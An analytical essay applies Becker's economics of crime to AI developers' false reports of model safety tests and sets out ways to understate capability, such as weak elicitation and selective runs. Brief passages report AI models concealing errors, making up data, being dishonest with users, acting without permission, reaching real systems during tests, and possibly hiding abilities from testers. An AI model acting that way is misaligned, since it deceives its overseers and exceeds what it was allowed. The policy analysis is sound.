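# Deterring misreporting when detection is unlikely, from Becker's economics of crime to AI developers

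## Becker's rule and false test reports by AI developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run most of the tests of whether their own models are dangerous, and they write the reports that governments, customers and the public rely on. A developer misreports when it knowingly gives a false or misleading account of those tests. The economics of law enforcement offers a way to analyze how large a penalty would have to be to deter misreporting. The field took its modern form in 1968, when the economist Gary Becker published a model of how offenders weigh their gain against the risk of punishment. Applied to test reports, the model implies that a false report is worthwhile for a developer if the gain from it exceeds the sanction multiplied by the chance of being sanctioned.

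### What developers report, and to whom

The best-known document is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests of the model's behaviour and of whether it could help people make chemical and biological weapons, how far it could speed up AI research and how well it could attack computer systems. Many of the results are judgements about whether the model has reached a threshold. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) from very low to low.

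In longer documents, developers make an overall case for safety. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, Anthropic defends eight claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways it could be wrong. Developers also report single incidents. According to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six in September 2026 under a new framework for reporting misalignment. Its models had concealed errors and made up data.

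Some of this reporting is now compulsory. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories write a Model Report, which includes a specification of how they intend the model to operate (GovAI, *Requirements for Model Specifications in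 the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and access to models, on the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Customers and investors read the same documents, customers to learn whether a model is safe to build on and investors to learn whether a bad test result will delay a product. The commentator Markus Brinsa argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. If so, a misleading system card could bring legal trouble even where no AI statute applies.

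### Why outsiders can seldom check

To check a published figure, an outsider would need the version of the model that the developer tested, the logs of the test runs, and a list of the runs left out of the report. The developer holds all of these. Experienced readers do examine system cards critically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers over one of its threat models. But such critics work from what Anthropic chose to publish.

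Invited evaluators see more, but the developer largely sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report for the company (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument without being able to tell whether its numbers match the logs.

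Anthropic has since gone further and begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its stated reason is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers now have METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is a real gain in independence, but they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

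California's lawmakers knowingly accepted this imbalance. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The report also calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the state's ability to verify those claims is still being developed.

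### Four forms of misreporting

The crudest way to falsify a test report is to change a number. For example, a developer might report that its model solved 42% of the tasks in a test when the log shows 62%. Anyone who obtains both documents can prove the report false, so this is the riskiest form of misreporting for the developer and probably the least common.

A developer can also understate a model's ability without making up any results, by running the same test several times and publishing only the lowest score. Scores vary from one run to the next. If they are normally distributed with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of four percentage points, the lowest of ten runs will be about 44% on average. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 48%, publishing only that run would let the model avoid them even though its average score is above the threshold. Developers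 can also use selection to make a model look better. Meta drew criticism in 2025 for entering a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking.

A deliberately weak attempt to bring out a capability is harder to prove. Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show its full ability, which includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, fine-tuning the model and allowing it enough computing time. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that wants a reassuring result can allow one attempt and report 20% without omitting a run or misstating a figure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison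 of eight developers, cites the relevant appendix of the European code, which requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. However, the state of the art changes quickly, and a tired team with a deadline may produce the same weak test as a dishonest team.

The remaining form is omission, in which the developer leaves out a test, a result or a whole category of risk. A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard omissions can be to classify. In May 2026 the company published a framework under which it would place each new model in a risk tier for each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. A watchdog group, the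 Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and had published no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and it had published evaluations under a different framework of its own. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the watchdog could find this gap by comparing the May framework with the system cards. Outsiders can't find an omission this way if a developer runs an alarming test they have never heard of and leaves it out of its report.

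### Honest error

A report can be wrong even if no one misreported. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's staff told Claude, in the prompt for a set of security tests, that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its transcripts. If an Anthropic employee had written in June that the tests ran in isolation, the statement would have been false but sincere. A report may also be wrong because a model concealed an ability from its testers, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report.

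Differences of judgement are even further from misreporting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but its reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and much other private data with the reviewers, and the two competent groups read the evidence differently without either deceiving anyone.

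Misreporting therefore differs from error in what the people behind the report knew. California law draws a similar line. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This is a fault-based rule, in the terms of Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). Under strict liability, anyone who causes harm pays, whereas under a fault-based rule only someone who fell short of a standard of conduct does. A fault-based rule protects honest developers but makes enforcement harder, because the enforcer must show both that the report was wrong and that its makers had no innocent reason for it. The California statute helps a little by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted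 information for five years.

### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), Becker explained crime using economists' usual account of choice rather than biology, upbringing or alienation. In this model, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders face different costs and benefits from other people, but need not have unusual motives. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it also covers false test reports.

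He wrote the offender's expected utility as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U(·) the value that the offender puts on a given income. If either p or f rises, the offence becomes less attractive. Adding up over all potential offenders gives the number of offences, O = O(p, f, u), which falls as p or f rises. The term u holds everything else that matters, such as earnings from lawful work and people's willingness to break the law at all. For test reports it would include the profit from an honest report and the scruples of the staff.

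Becker's larger aim was to find the best policy, and for that he added up what offences cost society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

D is the harm from offences, less what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting them, which rises with p. The last term is the cost of punishment. pO offences are punished, and each punishment costs society b times f. For a fine, b is close to zero because the money is only transferred, while for prison it is greater than one. Since enforcement uses resources, the policy that minimises L usually leaves some offences undeterred, and Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. With test reports, C would include the evaluators' salaries, the developer's time and the risk that secrets leak during inspections. Ordering a developer to withdraw a useful model would have a much higher b than a fine, because its customers would lose too.

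Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Montesquieu, Cesare Beccaria and above all Jeremy Bentham, whose 1789 work supplies much of the framework that economists still use. The subject then received little attention until Becker stated the problem formally and treated the probability of detection as something the state chooses. Becker described his essay as a resurrection and modernisation of Beccaria and Bentham.

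### The rule, with figures

Becker used f for the whole punishment. A developer can lose both money and reputation, so here f is the legal fine alone, R is the loss of reputation, and S = f + R is the whole sanction. The symbol p stands for the probability that a false report ends in a penalty, which requires someone to detect the report, prove it false and enforce the penalty.

Suppose that an honest report would leave the developer with a profit of V. A false one brings an extra gain g, which is whatever the developer earns or saves by it. With probability 1 − p the developer gets away with it and has V + g. With probability p it ends up with V + g − S. Its expected profit from misreporting is

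(1 − p)(V + g) + p(V + g − S) = V + g − pS

Subtracting the honest profit V leaves g − pS. So misreporting pays when

g > pS

and to deter it, S must be at least g/p. The honest profit V has dropped out of the comparison. A very profitable developer is no more honest than a struggling one under this rule, unless its profits also give it more to lose when caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would gain $300 million from a false report on a dangerous capability, with a 5% chance of sanction. The smallest sanction that deters is $300 million divided by 0.05, or $6 billion, which is twenty times the gain and 12% of a year's revenue.

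Everything that the developer loses on exposure counts towards the $6 billion. If the authorities also confiscate its $300 million gain, its other losses need to total only $5.7 billion. The fine in California's law adds almost nothing, because its maximum is $1 million per violation, a figure Forlini also reports. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million. At a 5% chance of sanction, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. Either reputational losses must make up nearly all of the rest, or the chance of sanction must rise, or the law must allow far higher fines, which has its own difficulties.

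### What the rule takes for granted

The rule describes someone who calculates, though Becker denied that this required perfect knowledge or lightning-fast arithmetic. For deterrence, it is enough that people tend to choose what benefits them. In the estimates available to Becker, murder and assault were not clearly less responsive to punishment than robbery or burglary, although he noted a common opinion that crimes of passion respond less than calculated ones such as embezzlement or antitrust violations. A test report, which may pass through managers and lawyers before publication, leaves more time for calculation than most offences do.

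Becker's rule also treats the probability of sanction, p, as known. Nobody has a record of false test reports, caught and uncaught, from which to estimate it, and deterrence depends on what the decision-maker believes p to be. If the hypothetical developer's executives believe that p is 10%, a sanction of $3 billion will deter them, but if they believe it is 2%, the sanction must be at least $15 billion.

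The decision to misreport also depends on attitude to risk. With S at exactly $6 billion, a false report has a 95% chance of gaining $300 million and a 5% chance of losing $5.7 billion, so its average gain is zero. An executive who is indifferent to risk would not care either way, one who dislikes risk would refuse, and one who enjoys it would accept. Becker showed that the same attitudes decide whether probability or severity matters more. A 10% chance of losing $3 billion and a 5% chance of losing $6 billion have the same expected cost, but someone who dislikes risk fears the larger loss more, while someone who seeks risk fears the likelier one more. We don't know which attitude AI developers have, though a company close to failure has little left to lose and may well gamble.

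The rule also assumes that only false reports are sanctioned. If honest developers are sometimes sanctioned too, honesty has less of an advantage, which changes the calculation.

### When several employees each shade a result

The rule also treats the developer as one person, but groups of employees write its test reports. Suppose the invented developer's policy sets an alarm at a score of 50%, and thorough testing would put the model at 58%. One engineer limits the number of attempts per task, which lowers the score by four points. A colleague discards some successful runs because a software tool crashed during them, which lowers it by three more, and the grader marks borderline answers as failures, which lowers it by another two. The report then gives a score of 49%, just below the alarm, even though each choice can be defended and nobody changed a number.

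Whether the developer misreported depends on who knew what. If a manager saw all the choices together, understood their effect and signed the report anyway, the developer misreported. If each employee knowingly slanted one step but none saw the combined effect, there were several small deceptions, but perhaps nobody knew that the final figure was misleading. If they all believed their choices were sound, the result was an honest error, even if it favored the developer.

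Becker's rule also applies to each employee's own gains and losses. Suppose an engineer will receive a $100,000 bonus if the model ships on time, and shading a test result to meet the deadline carries a 5% chance of being found out and losing a job worth $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so the engineer expects to gain by shading the result. This calculation doesn't include the $6 billion that the employer might lose. Polinsky and Shavell treat this principal-agent problem as an extension of the basic theory.

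A sanction on the company affects the engineer only through how the directors respond. They might have a second team re-score the logs, or they might stop tying bonuses to release dates. They might also avoid looking too closely, since a company cannot knowingly misreport what none of its managers knows. California's exception limits this because a statement must be reasonable as well as sincere, and directors who avoided checking would have trouble meeting the reasonableness condition. In Becker's rule, then, the developer's decision to misreport is the decision of whoever knew enough to see that the report was misleading and had the authority to stop it.

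## What a false report is worth to the developer

The smallest sanction that deters is g/p, so a percentage error in the estimate of the gain, g, produces the same percentage error in the sanction. Developers don't publish a figure for g, but an outsider can estimate it from the effects an honest report would have had. Reporting a bad test result can delay a release, oblige the developer to build safeguards, trigger legal duties, and drive away customers and investors. The gain from a false report is the value to the developer of avoiding these effects. If an honest report would have had none of them, g is zero and the developer has no reason to lie.

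### The cost of a delay

OpenAI recently accepted a delay of this kind. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it after its researchers raised concerns. The model had done poorly in alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A pause in training can delay several later models, so it may cost the company more than cancelling one release.

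The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in mid-November, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended October date. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 counted 75 days since the previous flagship (*GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, 2026). At that pace, a six-week delay uses up more than half the time a model has before its successor replaces it. Between the flagships, OpenAI did have two other new models to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, 2026).

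To put a price on a delay, multiply four numbers:

lost profit = weekly revenue × share of sales lost × weeks of delay × profit margin

The invented developer's revenue of $50 billion a year is about $960 million a week. This is realistic, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or nearly $1.3 billion a week. If a bad test result delays a model by six weeks and the developer loses 12% of its sales during that time, it loses about $690 million in revenue. Some of that revenue would have paid for the computing needed to serve customers. The data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its revenue after such direct costs. At that margin, the lost profit is $305 million, close to the $300 million in the example.

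The 12% is the least certain of these inputs, but Anthropic's growth provides a rough check. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company and blamed partly on models that compared poorly with its rivals'. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 2.9% a week. If the invented developer missed six weeks of growth at that rate, it would lose about $270 million in profit. One late model is unlikely to stop all growth at a company with other products, so 12% is probably high unless customers leave for a competitor and stay there.

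The 44% margin is a better guide to lost profit than the 11% adjusted operating margin Mowshowitz also reports, because the 11% is net of salaries and research, which the developer keeps paying for during a delay. But if the developer has already paid for its computing and can't use it for anything else, almost the whole $690 million is lost profit. If computing is scarce, a risk for Anthropic that an analyst describes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the developer can sell the same capacity to users of its older models and may lose very little.

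The estimate changes most if customers only postpone their purchases. The developer then loses six weeks' interest on $305 million, which is $3.5 million at 10% a year.

| What happens to the affected sales | Gain from avoiding the delay | Smallest sanction that deters at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All lost, computing already paid for | $690 million | $13.8 billion |
| All lost, computing costs saved | $305 million | $6.1 billion |
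| Half lost, half postponed | $154 million | $3.1 billion |
| All postponed by six weeks | $3.5 million | $70 million |

The bottom row is unlikely for a subscription business, because someone who goes without a subscription in October doesn't pay twice in November. It better fits a corporate customer that delays a large project until the new model is out and then buys everything it had planned.

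### Safeguards, legal duties and investors

Avoiding a safeguard can be worth as much to a developer as avoiding a delay. At a 44% margin, the invented developer spends $28 billion a year serving its customers. A safeguard that raised that cost by 1%, such as a second model that screens every conversation, would add $280 million a year. A false report that made the safeguard seem unnecessary would save the developer that amount every year until someone found out.

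Legal duties add less to the value of a false report than they seem to. A law that requires protections before release costs the developer mainly through the delay and the safeguards, so an estimate that already includes those should add only lawyers' time, paperwork and closer attention from regulators.

The value of a false report's effect on investors is harder to estimate. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus already warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is too general to reveal much about any one model, whereas a failed test might move the share price. PitchBook examined a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic, and a 0.1% fall from that would be $965 million, three times the g in the example. But a share price reflects the profits that investors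 expect, so adding the fall to the lost sales would count much of the same loss twice. The company itself benefits from a high share price mainly when it sells new shares. At other times the benefit goes to its shareholders, who include many of its staff.

### Penalties set by harm or by gain

The rule S = g/p sets the penalty by the offender's gain, but economists more often start from the harm the offence does. Polinsky and Shavell's survey describes a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to have it taken away. If the authorities always catch the firm and fine it the amount of the harm, it will pollute only when disposal would cost more than the damage. When the chance of sanction is p, the equivalent penalty is the harm divided by p. A harm-based penalty therefore allows offences that benefit the offender more than they harm others, whereas a gain-based penalty is meant to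 stop the offence altogether, however much the offender stands to gain.

If the authorities measure everything correctly, penalties based on harm and penalties based on gain both stop acts that do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, prefer to base penalties on harm because authorities make mistakes. If an act earns someone $1,000 and a court puts the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based penalty would still deter the $200,000 harm even if the court badly misjudged its size. They illustrated this with a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. When the court could misjudge gains and harms by up to $1, gain-based liability reduced social welfare (total gains minus total harms) by 32% from its best level, and harm-based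 liability reduced it by less than 1%. When the court could misjudge harm by up to $25, the loss under harm-based liability rose only to 4%.

The invented developer could exploit the same weakness. If a regulator estimates the developer's gain at $270 million instead of $300 million and sets the sanction at $5.4 billion, the developer still makes $30 million on average from a false report. Given the spread in the table above, the regulator's error would probably be larger than 10%.

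Polinsky and Shavell also suggest charging the gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely underestimates of it. As long as the total is below the harm, this reduces legal costs, since parties spend less fighting over smaller sums.

The case for pricing offences also depends on counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that some writers refuse to count it for certain offences, and that society would then want greater, perhaps complete, deterrence. The economist David Friedman does count it in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?* (1993), which draws on an argument he first published in 1981, but he still concludes that the penalty should not simply equal the harm. The general rule is to prevent an offence only if its net cost exceeds the cost of preventing it. If a television is worth $500 to its owner and $400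 to a thief, the theft wastes $100, and spending another $200 on police and courts to stop it would waste more.

Prevention can also save money, because nobody has to catch and punish people who were deterred. In Friedman's example, each offence does $1,000 of harm, and enforcement costs half the expected punishment per offence. Raising that punishment from $1,000 to $1,100 reduces the number of offences from 100 a year to 50, and enforcement costs fall by $22,500, from $50,000 to $27,500. The deterred offences would have brought their offenders about $2,500 more than they cost the victims, so society is $20,000 better off with a punishment above the harm.

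False safety reports seem to be among the offences worth stopping altogether. Even if a safety rule may be too strict, and a lie that brings out a useful model six weeks early might do more good than harm, the developer could report the true result and argue openly for release. Friedman similarly argues that a person who values a television more than its owner does can buy it instead of stealing it. Each false report also takes up investigators' time and makes readers doubt honest reports, and deterrence prevents both.

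Harm is also a poor basis for the sanction because it is too hard to estimate. Suppose that a false report slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the report adds one chance in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the harm-based sanction, at p = 5%, is $2 billion. The developer would still gain $200 million on average. If the report adds one chance in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the sanction is $200 billion, or four years' revenue. Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart. Polinsky and Shavell's argument holds despite large errors about harm, but not when a hundredfold error can put the estimate below the gain.

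Penalising false reports only after they caused harm would be worse. Most would never lead to a catastrophe, so most offenders would never pay, and after the worst catastrophes no developer could afford a large enough penalty. The authorities would have to penalise false reports whether or not anyone was hurt.

A penalty based on the developer's gain, with a wide margin added, therefore suits false reports better. Polinsky and Shavell cite American precedents, including an environmental statute that sets penalties at no less than what the polluter gained by complying late. The racketeering statute allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. Doubling the example's g would raise the sanction to $12 billion, enough to deter a developer whose true gain was up to $600 million. It would not deter one that had already paid for its computing and stood to gain $690 million.

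### When the developer forfeits the gain

The $6 billion in the example assumes that the developer keeps its $300 million even when caught. If it has to give the money up, it gains g with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p. Misreporting then pays only when

(1 − p)g > pS

and the smallest sanction that deters is g(1 − p)/p, which is where the earlier figure of $5.7 billion comes from. The computer scientists Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use the same condition for AI agents that report to one another under random audits. In their model the audit comes before the decision, so an agent that is caught never receives the gain. A check on a test report before release would have the same effect.

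Forfeiture always reduces the additional sanction by exactly g. When detection is rare, this reduction is small, only 5% of the total in the example. At a 50% chance of sanction, it would halve the amount from $600 million to $300 million. The developer's total loss on being caught stays the same because the forfeited gain makes up the difference.

Forfeiture is also difficult to carry out. A developer can't hand back six weeks' lead over its competitors, so the authorities would have to estimate what the lead was worth, which raises all the difficulties described above. If they recovered only half of the $300 million, the remaining sanction would have to be $5.85 billion.

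### The employee's stakes

Relative to income, a false report can be worth more to the person who writes it than to the company. At an 11% operating margin, the invented developer earns $5.5 billion a year. The false report would add about 5% to one year's profit, and a $6 billion sanction would take about 13 months' profit. On a salary of $400,000, the engineer described earlier stood to gain a $100,000 bonus, or a quarter of a year's pay, and risked a job worth $1 million, or two and a half years' pay. Deterring the engineer at a 5% chance of being caught would require a loss of $2 million, or five years' pay.

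Shares complicate this, because stock market listings could make many AI company employees very wealthy, as Freedman points out in *Anthropic files for IPO*. Suppose the engineer owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $965 billion. The engineer's part of the company's $300 million gain is only about $1,550, far too little to lie for. But if an honest report would cut the share price by 5% just before the engineer is free to sell, it would cost the engineer $250,000. The engineer might also sell the shares and quit before anyone discovers the lie, leaving the company to face the sanction.

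Exposure could ruin an employee who stays. Outside investors can spread their money over many companies, but the engineer may have a career and most of a family's savings tied to one. If the engineer lost the job after exposure and the shares fell 20%, the total loss would be $2 million, just enough to deter misreporting at a 5% chance of exposure. Owning shares can therefore tempt an employee to misreport just before selling, but deter one who has to keep them.

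## How likely a false report is to be caught and punished

The $6 billion sanction in the worked example is based on a 5% chance that a false report ends in a penalty. The chance can be this low even though regulators, journalists and rival companies all read the report, because a developer pays a penalty only if several things happen in turn. The full sequence is unlikely even if each step is fairly likely.

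### From suspicion to penalty

For a false report to be punished, someone has to check the facts behind it, and the evidence they find has to contradict it. An investigator then has to show that the people responsible knew the report was misleading. Finally, an authority must decide to act, and the penalty must survive negotiation and appeal. Each illustrative probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

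| Link | Chance that it holds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks behind the report | 40% | 40% |
| The evidence shows a discrepancy | 60% | 24% |
| An investigator traces the discrepancy to intent | 50% | 12% |
| An authority acts | 60% | 7.2% |
| The penalty survives challenge | 70% | 5.0% |

None of these probabilities is especially pessimistic. Five links at 55% each would give the same 5%, and even five at 80% would give only 33%.

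The second link includes the power of any statistical test the investigator uses, which is the probability that the test flags a false report. The 60% used here is an assumption. A perfect test would raise p only to 8.4%, because a report with a known discrepancy still has a 21% chance of ending in a penalty (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The smallest sanction that deters would fall from $6 billion to about $3.6 billion. Improving the first link could raise p further, to 12.6% if someone looked behind every report.

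A single piece of evidence, such as an email in which a manager orders a colleague to delete a bad run, can prove both that a report doesn't match the results and that the mismatch was deliberate. Both are harder to prove if the developer keeps no logs.

The developer's reputation can suffer before the chain is complete. Customers may leave as soon as they hear of a discrepancy, and in the table an investigator finds one 24% of the time. The worked example applies the same 5% probability to the fine and to the loss of reputation, so it may understate the developer's expected loss.

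### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Economists have estimated how much company fraud goes undetected, though nobody can count the false test reports that go unnoticed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) based their estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. Late that year a scandal broke over the accounts of its client Enron, an energy company, and all of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

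The economists counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001. The people behind them couldn't have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred them. The economists also assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supported this by finding that Andersen's clients had corrected their published accounts no more often than similar companies with other auditors. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, any difference in how many frauds came to light must come from the difference in scrutiny.

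Suppose a share F of companies in each group commits fraud. Ordinary scrutiny exposes a fraction h of those frauds, and the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposes a larger fraction k. Dividing the exposure rate in the ordinary group by the rate among Andersen's clients gives

Fh / Fk = h/k

The unknown F cancels, so the ratio equals h/k. Since k can't be more than 1, h can't be more than the ratio. For example, if frauds came to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny would expose at most a third of all frauds. If the new auditors and journalists found only three-quarters of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny would expose a quarter.

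The estimated ratio depended on the type of misconduct. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections of accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, published an enforcement release. The economists' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. From this they calculated that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

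The companies settled these fraud allegations before any verdict, partly because directors' insurance doesn't cover executives whom a court convicts, so the economists could not establish intent. Their estimate therefore best matches the first two links of the chain. Using 33% instead of the table's 24% would raise p to about 7% and lower the smallest sanction that deters to $4.3 billion.

The paper also has some evidence on whether authorities act. Between 2001 and 2014 the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders brought about 220 class actions. The two figures cover different kinds of cases, but Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every fraud. The table's 60% for this link may be too high.

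For secret tests of AI models, a detection rate of 33% is probably too high. It is an upper limit even for company accounts, which are much easier to check. Listed companies follow common accounting rules and pay an outside auditor every year, and if they invent profits, the matching cash will eventually be missing. Specialist lawyers also search their statements for misrepresentations whenever the share price drops sharply. Test results leave no such trail, so if a developer falsely reports that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, and nobody ever tries to make one with it, the lie may never come out. Once a model is public, some users will probe it for dangerous abilities, which could expose a crude lie. They are much less likely to notice that the developer changed a score from just above a threshold to just below it.

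### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They collected about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the exposure, rather than who became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

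Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. Journalists exposed 13%, as did regulators from outside the financial markets, such as those that oversee a particular industry. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC only 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain this largely by how hard it is for each group to get the information. An employee or an industry regulator comes across evidence during ordinary work, while a securities regulator or a lawyer has to search for it. People with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than those who relied on public information. That advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to the largest cases, perhaps because outsiders search harder when more is at stake. If a model test is secret, though, outsiders may have no evidence to search.

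Exposing fraud carried risks for employees and auditors. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the cases with a named employee, 82% involved a claim that the company had fired the person, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors who exposed a client were more likely to lose that client than auditors who kept quiet. An outside evaluator that tests models at a developer's invitation may similarly worry about not being invited back. But after a 2002 accounting standard gave US auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%, so a formal duty may partly overcome their reluctance.

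These shares allow a rough estimate for AI, assuming at first that only employees can expose a false test report. If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, they expose about 6% of all frauds. Adding the auditors' 10%, as a stand-in for invited evaluators, raises the figure to 9%. With 6% to 9% in place of the table's 24%, p falls to between 1.2% and 1.9%, and the smallest sanction that deters is between $16 billion and $25 billion. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the economists recorded only who exposed each fraud first. Some employees would have spoken up later if a journalist hadn't done so first, and some journalists may have had a secret tip from an employee.

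### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Outsiders can expose a well-hidden fraud without inside help if they can repeat the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the work hoping to show that diesels sold in America were cleaner than those in Europe. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

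After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. It pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

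The road tests provided the first two links at little cost. Volkswagen couldn't sell its new cars without regulators' approval, so regulators were then able to get it to admit intent, which is usually the hardest part to prove. California's AI law requires developers to publish information but not to wait for a licence, so the state can't put similar pressure on them.

Even so, Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years when it confessed. Such a long delay weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a $6 billion sanction due in seven years is worth only $3.1 billion today, so the hypothetical developer would need to face a sanction of almost $12 billion then to be deterred as much as by $6 billion now.

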